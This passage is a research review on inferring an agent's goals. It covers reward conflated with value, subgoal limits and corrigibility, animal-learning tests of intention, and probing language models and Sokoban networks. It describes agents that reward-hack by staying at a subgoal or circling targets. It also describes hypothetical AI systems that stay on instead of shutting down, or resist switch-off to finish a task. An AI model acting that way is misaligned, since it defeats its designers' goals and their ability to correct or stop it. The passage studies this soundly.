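The designers might have set the subgoal's reward too high because the subgoal is valuable. The *value* of a state, V\*, is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward under the best policy, after subtracting that policy's average reward per step from the reward at each step. Starting at the subgoal saves the agent an average wait of 100 steps, each of which would lower that total by the average reward of about 0.186. The subgoal's value is therefore about 18.6 higher than the common state's, and the end's value is about 19.8 higher.

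Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy r̂ *conflates* the true reward r with value if it is a mixture of the two:

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V\*

Here c can be any positive number and k any constant, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which policy is best. The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. In the example, β is about 0.1, so the proxy is roughly nine parts reward to one part value. With the same M and ε, a β of just over 0.06 would be enough to keep the agent at the subgoal.

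Their Theorem 1 shows that even slight conflation can be this harmful. For any fixed degree of conflation, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best by the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β², which for β = 0.1 means an ε below 1/30 and an M above 900. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the agent above goes wrong with an M of only 20.

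### Learning the wrong reward from sensible choices

Designers often have a program learn the reward function from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she enjoys vegetables more or prefers the taste of ice cream but eats vegetables for her health. If she enjoys vegetables more, an AI assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

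In a common method, a person compares short clips of behaviour. The program assumes she tends to choose the clip with the higher total reward, and looks for the reward function that best explains her choices. But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends, just as someone choosing between two cars thinks about how well each will age. In an earlier model by Marklund and Van Roy, the person judges a clip by the rewards it contains plus the value of the state it ends in.

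Theorem 2 covers the case where the person chooses this way but the program assumes she considers only reward. Suppose each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same starting state, the comparisons connect all the states, and the program has unlimited data. The starting state's reward is the same in both clips, so it cancels out. The person then chooses according to the value of the two final states, but the program attributes her choices to their reward. It therefore learns a reward function equal to the value function plus a constant, so β = 1.

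By Theorem 3, an agent trained on this function in the three-state example stays at the subgoal whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), or about 1.01 when ε is 1/100. With M = 20 and the common state's learned reward set to 0, the learned function gives about 18.6 per step for staying at the subgoal and about 0.38 for the intended policy. From longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone, which Marklund and colleagues say still causes severe misalignment. The person in this example chooses sensibly, and the error comes from the program's assumption about how she chooses.

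Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. They expect trouble where an agent can't often visit the states with high reward but can often visit a state with high value and a reward well below average. If ε were 1/2 in the example, the intended policy would earn 5.25 per step as measured by the proxy, and the agent would follow that policy.

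Their clearest evidence from practice is a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, which trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward function gave high rewards for climbing, so the agent stayed on the top rung and never finished the level. (Researchers have also found that a language model tended to go for a key that was no use to it.) Hand-written rewards can have similar effects. An agent in a boat-racing game was rewarded for hitting targets along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same ones. An agent learning to ride a bicycle circled its goal because it received a reward for moving closer.

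Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist is supposed to cure patients who can't stop washing their hands. It learns its reward from human therapists' transcripts, in which they begin by asking a patient to resist the urge for a minute. If it earns some reward for each short success and none after the patient is cured, it may keep asking for one minute and never cure anyone. In the second, people want an AI system to shut down, and the system earns some reward for each step it takes towards shutting down. It may then stay on to keep taking those steps.

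In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that designers can reward progress without changing which policy is best if they reward *changes* in some measure of progress instead of the level reached. In the example, they could add the change in value at each step to the true reward. The agent would gain about 18.6 points on reaching the subgoal and 1.2 on reaching the end, and lose all 19.8 when it returned to the common state. If it stayed at the subgoal, it would gain nothing and still lose 1 point per step under the true reward. This works if the designers already have a separate statement of the true reward, but a program learning from people's choices still has to find one.

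### What a subgoal must leave intact

An agent that treats a subgoal as an end also ignores what the rest of the plan needs. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, argued in 2025 that every subgoal carries an implicit limit, which is that pursuing it should not make the other subgoals much harder to achieve. In their example, someone's only end is to bake a chocolate cake. She doesn't care if the oven melts after the cake is done, but she does care if it melts while she is out buying cocoa powder, because she still needs it. The woman choosing between two cars faced the same kind of limit, since buying a car had to leave her enough money for fuel and food.

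The limits are broader in a restaurant. A chef who bakes a cake for one customer doesn't know what other customers will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that another dish might need. If he has eggs left over, he puts them where the other chefs will look for them. Clean plates, free counter space and money are useful for almost every dish. A chef who cared only about his own cake might take as much of these as he could. But if he bakes the cake for the sake of the restaurant, he leaves them for his colleagues and perhaps wipes down a counter.

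Wentworth and Lorell hope this could help researchers build *corrigible* AI systems, which allow people to correct them and switch them off. If the same limits apply to most subgoals, whatever end they serve, then a system that respected them everywhere would seldom get in anyone's way. They suggest such a system might not need a terminal goal at all. This is still a research proposal, and the first task is to state exactly what the limits are.

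Max Harms agreed that any agent-like process pursuing a subgoal should let the larger agent change or stop it. But he objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and that agents who know they share an end will coordinate whether or not they are pursuing subgoals. He predicted that a system with no terminal goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason why it would respect agents with other ends. Wentworth replied that the limits would rule this out if it interfered with many other plans, and that the system would make whatever it did build available to those plans.

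Harms then restated the proposal, showing how much it depends on these limits. An agent can protect its end by checking whether each action would harm that end, or by making only small, local and reversible changes. A system without a terminal goal has nothing to check its actions against, so it has to rely entirely on general limits. These limits may not always give the right answer, even in the restaurant. A head chef who closes the kitchen for renovation stops all the other chefs from cooking, but the restaurant may be better for it. To decide whether the closure is worthwhile, someone has to know what the restaurant is for.

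The limits also protect only those whose plans the agent takes into account. As one reader pointed out, a chef's care for the kitchen does little to keep it habitable for cockroaches. Police and armies often succeed by ruining other people's plans, so a rule against that would stop them from working. An agent powerful enough to do without anyone's cooperation would lose nothing by ignoring the limits, unless it already cared about the people they protect.

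## Testing what an action is for

A neighbour sees the woman drive to the shop every Saturday. She may go because she needs food, because it has become a habit, or because she enjoys the drive. All three explanations fit what he has seen, and they would still fit after another year of identical Saturdays. To tell them apart, he needs to see what she does when her circumstances change.

| Change | If she drives to get food | If she drives from habit | If she drives for pleasure |
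|---|---|---|---|
| An illness puts her off food | She stays at home | She drives | She drives |
| Groceries arrive whether or not she drives | She stays at home | She drives | She drives |
| The car becomes unpleasant to drive | She drives | She drives | She stays at home |

The first two changes correspond to the standard tests in research on animal learning. In *outcome devaluation*, the experimenter makes the outcome worthless to the animal and checks whether the animal performs the action less often. In *contingency degradation*, the experimenter breaks the link between the action and the outcome, for example by delivering food just as often when the animal does nothing as when it acts.

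The lecture notes *Instrumental Actions* explain that devaluation changes the desire for the outcome, and contingency degradation changes the belief that the action will bring it about. A habit depends on neither, because past rewards gave the connection between situation and response its strength. The notes still count habitual actions as instrumental because habits exist to bring about outcomes that used to be rewarding. In that sense, a woman who drives to the shop from habit is driving there for food, even if she no longer wants any.

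### Rats that went off their reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food it had pressed for, and a control group an aversion to the free food, by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

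The rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing. In both experiments, rats that had come to dislike the food they had earned with the lever pressed less than the controls. The controls had also been ill and come to dislike a food, and later tests confirmed that their aversion was about as strong. So neither illness nor a general dislike of food explains the difference. If pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that it now led to something nasty. Without the pellets, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brought this food, and that this food was now bad.

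*Stimulus control of habits* (2023) describes rats that behaved in the opposite way. They no longer liked their sugar pellets, but in a test without pellets they pressed the lever as much as rats that still liked them. They pressed less than the other rats only when pressing delivered the pellets.

It seems that a rat may also fail the test because it has to discover that it dislikes an outcome before it stops taking the earlier steps towards it. In Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, 16 thirsty rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, to get sugar solution. Half received the injection straight after a session with sugar, and the other half six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected straight away performed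 the second action less often than the others but the first action just as often. In a follow-up experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after being ill also cut back on the first action. Similarly, the woman might set off for the shop as usual if she had not yet noticed that she had gone off bread.

### Whether practice makes a habit

Learning theories predict that actions become more habitual with practice, and some experiments on rats support this. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the appearance of a lever signalled the start of each trial. After one session, 13 rats pressed the lever less if they had just eaten their fill of the reward, but after six sessions, eating their fill no longer reduced their pressing.

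But practice doesn't always have this effect. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed, and found that sensitivity to devaluation seemed to grow with training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol were on average still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, though individual rats differed. A 2019 review, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reports that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. An observer therefore can't infer that the woman drives from habit just because she has made the trip hundreds of times.

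The evidence that long training creates habits in people is weaker still. The experiment that had seemed to show this effect was run by Tricomi and colleagues. People pressed keys to earn M&M's or Fritos, and patterns on a screen showed which snack they could earn. One group trained for a day and another for three days, and everyone then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterward, but the three-day group kept pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failures to produce habits by long training, including attempts to repeat this experiment. Two later teams also found that the extra days of training made no difference.

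However, most people in each group had not cut back at all, and both teams concluded that a single day had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. The participants knew they wouldn't have to eat it straight away, so they might have been saving it for later or pressing because they were bored.

To check, the researchers ran a similar experiment with money. They trained 107 students for one day or three, then made one of the two outcomes cost money instead of earning it. The amount of training again made no difference, but this time most people adjusted their responses to the outcomes' new values. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the change. In the two earlier teams' data, too, people were more likely to keep responding for the snack if eating had put them off it less.

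This makes the test more reliable when an action declines than when it continues. If an action becomes less frequent when its outcome loses value, the outcome was probably part of the reason for it. An action that continues may be a habit, or its outcome may still be worth something. For example, a woman who drives to the shop when her fridge is full may be stocking up for winter. Habits do appear in some experiments when people have to respond very quickly, though the same people respond according to the outcome when they have more time.

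### A definition of intending an outcome

These tests show whether an outcome matters to an action, but an action has many outcomes. When the woman buys a car and drives to the shop, she ends up with a car and a meal, and she also produces exhaust fumes. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition that separates the outcomes she acted for from the rest. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

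Take the evening when there were no taxis or deliveries, and buying the car scored 648 points.

- *Eating.* Suppose that staying at home would feed her whenever driving would have, which is 95 times in 100. Staying at home would then score 950, so she intended to eat.
- *Having a car.* Suppose that a car would be outside her house even if she did not buy one. She could drive it for the price of the fuel and score 948, so she intended to have a car.
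- *The fumes.* Suppose that staying at home would also fill the street with fumes. Staying at home would still leave her hungry and score 0, so she did not intend the fumes.

Ward and colleagues use the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. But he would still want to start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy her car. This doesn't necessarily excuse him. Their definition covers what lawyers call direct intent, while the wider notion of indirect intent includes side effects the person knew were almost certain.

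The definition also covers means. A robot that has to fetch coffee gets the beans, operates the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off before it has finished. It intends the result of each step, because if that result were guaranteed, it could skip the step. An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

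### Several reasons, and luck

The simple definition can fail when an agent has several reasons for acting. Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would be enough by itself. Suppose each is worth $90 to her and she gives $100, so she gains $270 − $100 = $170. If she kept her money and got the tax deduction anyway, she would gain only $90, so she would still prefer to give. The simple definition therefore implies that she did not intend to get the deduction, and by the same reasoning that she did not intend to help people or look good to her friends.

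Ward and colleagues therefore let the observer guarantee a set of outcomes together, provided no smaller part of the set would be enough. Any two of Alice's benefits are worth $180, which is more than $170, but one is not enough. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intended all three. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but she did not intend that, because any set that includes the mailing list and is enough would still be enough without it.

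A similar rule covers outcomes that come about by luck. Suppose a spy signals to enemy submarines to send them into minefields. Sometimes a signal fails to arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it reaches the minefield, the spy wanted that outcome but did not intentionally cause it, since it would have happened whatever he did. Under the definition, outcomes are therefore guaranteed only in the circumstances where the guarantee is needed to make the alternative just as good. Likewise, the woman does not intentionally cause her dinner on an evening when her neighbour would have fed her anyway.

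Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects that outcome and the outcome affects its utility. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a path must lead from the decision through the outcome to the utility. If the woman does not care about fumes, no path leads from the fumes to her utility, so she can't intend them. But such a path is not enough. If she dislikes fumes, they affect her utility, yet she still doesn't intend them.

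Ward and colleagues' definition corrects an earlier one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018). On the earlier definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it acts in order to influence the matter, the outcome is possible given what it does, and no other possible outcome is better. For example, a program might recommend videos with the goal of keeping people watching for as long as possible. Its best result comes when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't influence whether that happens. On the earlier definition, the program intends this result but does not intend to keep users watching while they are awake. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends to keep users watching while they are awake but does not intend them to fall asleep with the app running.

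### Fixing an outcome and watching the response

An observer often doesn't know an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that uses only behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. This resembles the test in which a rat gets its food whether or not it presses the lever. The two versions agree if the agent would choose the best policy whatever outcome was guaranteed and would switch policies only when it gained by switching.

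Ward and colleagues first applied the test to published results on learning agents that play *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end in the same test, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They could not rule out that the coin was one of several reasons for the first agent's behaviour, because testing every combination of outcomes was not feasible.

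They then tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to get emergency help. When it was also told that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that its first answer was meant to get him medical help. In another test, GPT-4 had to get a user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple". When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana".

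One result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised that the instructions were for C-4 until the user mentioned it. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. When the only way to guarantee an outcome is to mention it, an observer can't be sure whether the model is responding to the guarantee or to something else about the mention. The same problem could affect the other examples, which are demonstrations and not large experiments.

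### Whether any behaviour fits some goal

A more general objection to inferring goals from behaviour is that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. One could invent a function that gives 1 to exactly the movements the woman made last Saturday and 0 to all others, and she would have maximised it perfectly. A stone maximises a function that rewards lying still. Learning that an agent maximises a utility function therefore does not help anyone predict what it will do.

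The usual reply is that a goal must help to predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when they do this. Suppose the route to the shop has 20 junctions, and the woman can turn left or right at each. The invented function has to list all 20 turns, and it doesn't predict what she will do if the bridge is closed. The explanation that she wants to get to the shop is much shorter. Together with what she knows about the roads, it predicts that she will take the hill road when the bridge is closed and look for a bus if her car breaks down.

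MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The observer guesses that the mouse wants the cheese and gives a utility of 1 to getting it and −1 to missing it. A mouse may want cheese but be bad at finding it, so the observer considers agents of every level of competence. An agent with competence β chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The observer picks the β that best predicts the mouse, and compares the result with guessing at random among the n available actions:

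goal-directedness = max_β E[log P_β(action)] − log(1/n)

E is the average over what the mouse actually does, and the logarithms are natural. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2, and the average log-probability is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two actions. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as predictable, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give it a negative score.

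A mouse that always turns left is perfectly regular, but it scores 0 for cheese because knowing where the cheese is does not help to predict the mouse's turns. The measure avoids the triviality objection because the observer defines the possible goals in terms of results, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leaves out its movements. If the observer includes the movements, every mouse that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for some goal, and the objection returns. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. They also mention another solution, penalising complicated utility functions.

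The measure was tested on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff by wind. The more often the agent moved at random, the lower it scored. Agents that always chose the best move also scored lower when the goal covered more squares, because success then gave less evidence that they were aiming at it. But the score stayed high when the observer could choose the goal that best fitted the agents' behaviour, because they always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if they wanted only those.

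The measure can also fail to distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a target only through some intermediate state, it will appear at least as directed towards that state as towards the target. If the shop is the only place where the woman can get food, she will appear at least as keen on being at the shop as on eating. To tell which she wants, the neighbour has to see whether she still goes when the shop can't provide food, for example when the shelves are empty.

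The score can also change with the circumstances. Two nearly identical agents may get very different scores if one early choice sends them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an agent's real goals should still predict its behaviour when circumstances change, unlike goals that fitted by coincidence, but they leave this to future work.

### What behaviour leaves open

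An observer who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an AI system that always takes the action it believes is best and knows exactly what each action leads to in its training environment.

In their example, a medical AI whose goal is for patients to recover chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The table shows how many patients recover, and how many recoveries the AI would predict with the drug under two models of how the treatments work.

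| Treatment | Ordinary patients | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything that happens to ordinary patients, including their blood pressures. But an AI with the first model would choose B for patients on the drug, and an AI with the second would choose A. An observer who has seen the AI treat only ordinary patients can't tell which model it has.

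The gap comes from patients whom nobody has seen at that blood pressure. Only 40% of ordinary patients have it naturally. With treatment B, all of that 40% recover, so if the drug gave everyone that blood pressure, between 40% and 100% would recover, depending on how many of the other patients did. With treatment A, half of the 40% recover, so the range is 20% to 80%. An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The ranges would have been narrower if that blood pressure had been more common in training. Watching the AI in several environments can also narrow them.

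Other results show limits on what behaviour can reveal. If an AI learns that its environment has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't let an observer rule out any action it might take next. An observer also can't tell from behaviour whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared just as well if they had belonged to a different group. But behaviour does narrow down what an AI could believe about the harm it causes.

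An AI may also have learned to want something that correlates with recovery rather than recovery itself. Suppose an observer knows that the AI's own idea of health agrees with the medical test in at least 90% of the cases where the test finds a patient healthy. The observer can still set limits on the AI's preferences, though the limits are wider. An observer who knows nothing about how the two are related can't set any limits.

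Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. If a maze contains no cheese, no route is a better way for a mouse to pursue cheese than any other, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it wants cheese. The same is true if the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 in a maze with no cheese, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score there. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. On that reading, 0 is the right score, and the observer should test the mouse in a maze that contains cheese.

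It is harder to tell what an action is for in the example with two mice. If both mice are after the same cheese and one walks away from it, that mouse may be bad at following a scent or may be bluffing. To tell which, the observer has to work out what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The neighbour has a similar problem if the woman knows he is watching, because she might drive past the shop just to mislead him.

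Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so looking inside an agent may not avoid these difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The second program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly, but the program may have missed a pattern in the raw weights that another method would reveal.

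Rajcic and Søgaard's most general objection is that behaviour never determines exactly what a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from other mice. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, rather than a property of the system, though they accept that such measures can be useful. The fit is not arbitrary, because "wants cheese" predicts more of what the mouse does than "wants to turn left". An observer can also narrow the goal down by offering the mouse other food, or by feeding it first. Similarly, the neighbour could bring the woman rice to find out whether she wants bread in particular. If she eats the rice and stays at home, he still won't know whether she would have done the same with soup.

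## Testing language models and other trained networks

The neighbour sees each Saturday only once and can't look inside the woman's head. Researchers studying a trained neural network, however, can put it in the same situation a hundred times with one thing changed, record what it computes along the way, and alter those computations to see whether its behaviour changes.

### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a maze as text, with one symbol for each square, and had to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right. It could reason in writing before each move. In plain mazes, it chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids, but only 78.7% of the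 time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so a bias towards one direction can't explain how well it did.

The researchers then blocked the way to the goal with a locked door and added a key that opened it. Getting the key was now a subgoal, and the model reached the goal in 100% of runs.

When they removed the door but left the key, the key became useless, much as a lever does in contingency degradation. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it collected the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

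Some of these figures are stronger evidence than others. The 75% describes a small number of moves, because fewer than 3% of the moves in the maze with no door were wrong, and some of those would have gone towards the key by luck. The drop from 75.5% to 71.4% is about four runs in 100, which could easily be chance. The 67.3% is too far from half to be chance, but the model might have favoured that path anyway. A planner even slightly unsure whether it needed the key would also have taken that path, since collecting the key there took no extra moves. The 17% is harder to explain this way if the key lay off the shortest route, because fetching it would then have taken extra moves.

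Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training texts to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions for the maze did not fully override this. If so, the key is like money that someone keeps saving after forgetting what it was for, except that the model acquired the attraction from text and not from its own successes in the maze. Alternatively, the instructions may have made the key look important, because they explained the symbols for keys and doors. Replacing the key with an object that has no such associations would help distinguish these explanations.

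In either case, the key distracted the model but did not replace the goal. The model nearly always went on to the goal, unlike the Atari agent that stayed on the top rung of its ladder. Tests of one small model in three kinds of maze can't show whether larger models have the same weakness, or whether it would affect tasks such as booking travel or writing software.

### Ability and willingness

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or able to do it but not making full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their score compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

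goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average of 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 16.2 cm, and it averages 15.9 cm. Its score is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. Regardless of its skill, a model scores 1 if it does its best and 0 if it chooses blocks at random.

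To find out what a model could achieve, the researchers tested it on each part of the task separately. In the tower task, it had to find the two tallest of three, four or five blocks. Each measurement was typically off by about 10%, but the model could measure a block any number of times and average the results. In a separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used the errors from that test to simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower task by a model that measured each block just as carefully and then picked the two blocks with the highest estimates.

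In other tasks, the goal was two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model only had to name the arrangement. In another, it had to build the towers while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The hardest task combined building with measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1 but seemed to fall a little short when they had to measure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. The length of the text the models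 had to track did not explain the drop.

More skilled models were also not always more willing to use their skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests the score measures something general about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

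The score measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers may also have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would give them a reason to stop measuring early. Such a model might be satisficing, like the woman who orders the first delivery that is good enough. The method also depends on the model understanding how the parts of the task fit together, and the researchers had to prompt the models to consider more than one arrangement. The models are now well over a year old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

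### A map of the maze

A model that takes a wrong turn may still be aiming at the goal but have a mistaken picture of the maze, like the man who mistook petrol for gin. To find out what GPT-OSS-20B "believed", Arghal and colleagues recorded its *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, just before it began to reason and just after it finished. They then trained *probes*, small programs meant to predict some fact from the activations alone.

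One probe identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy, and a simpler probe did much worse. The first probe often marked several squares around the true positions of the model and the goal, and it often missed walls. But its best estimate of either position was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

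The researchers next compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map the probe had produced. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on this map. They conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map of the maze and not from the lack of a goal. The figure may overstate the case, because two of the four directions in an open maze often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move can fit an inaccurate map by luck. Overall, the moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the map (87% compared with 83%), so the probe had missed some of the information the model was using.

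Another probe output predictions for the model's next ten moves all at once, so it could not use one move to predict the next. The table shows how often the first prediction was correct and how often the first five were all correct.

| | First move | First five moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0.1% |
| Before reasoning | 41.5% | 7.3% |
| After reasoning | 66.5% | below 7.3% |

Reasoning seems to make the model's representation of the next move clearer and its representation of the later route less clear. But the evidence that it represents the longer route is weak, because a probe that had learned only that routes tend to run straight would also beat random guessing over five moves.

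A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a maze where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model processes text in a series of layers. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, did not change the model's moves. Replacing them in every layer at once did change them, but only at the text of the maze or just before the model gave its move. Changing everything the network computes about the maze is close to giving it a different maze, so the experiment does not establish whether the model acts on the map and plan that the probes found.

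### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The evidence is much better for networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that learned the game by trial and error on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. Its designers had not given it a model of how moves change the board or a procedure for searching through possible moves.

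The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would step onto it and whether a box would leave it, and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, so the network seemed to do part of what a planner does when it works back from a goal. It sometimes began with an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network used the time to improve its plan.

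They then changed the network's plan in levels they had designed with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They altered its activations so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and the start of the long route as the way to go. They counted a change as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The ranges in the table cover the network's three layers.

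| Route they changed | Success | Success with random changes of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

In this case, changing the internal plan did change the behaviour, and over a whole level, not just for the next move.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network of the same design sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level. The steps achieve nothing on the board, but they give the network more time to compute before it commits to a course of action, and its training encouraged them. An observer who judged each step by its effect on the boxes would mistakenly think these steps were wasted.

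Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the plan forms. The network has 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means a box there will later move in a particular direction. These high numbers mark out paths, which the network's connections extend one square at a time from boxes and from targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers that travel back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

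When the researchers wiped the information that 59 of these path channels carried from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the channels for box movements made the network take a different action that the researchers had chosen 86.3% of the time.

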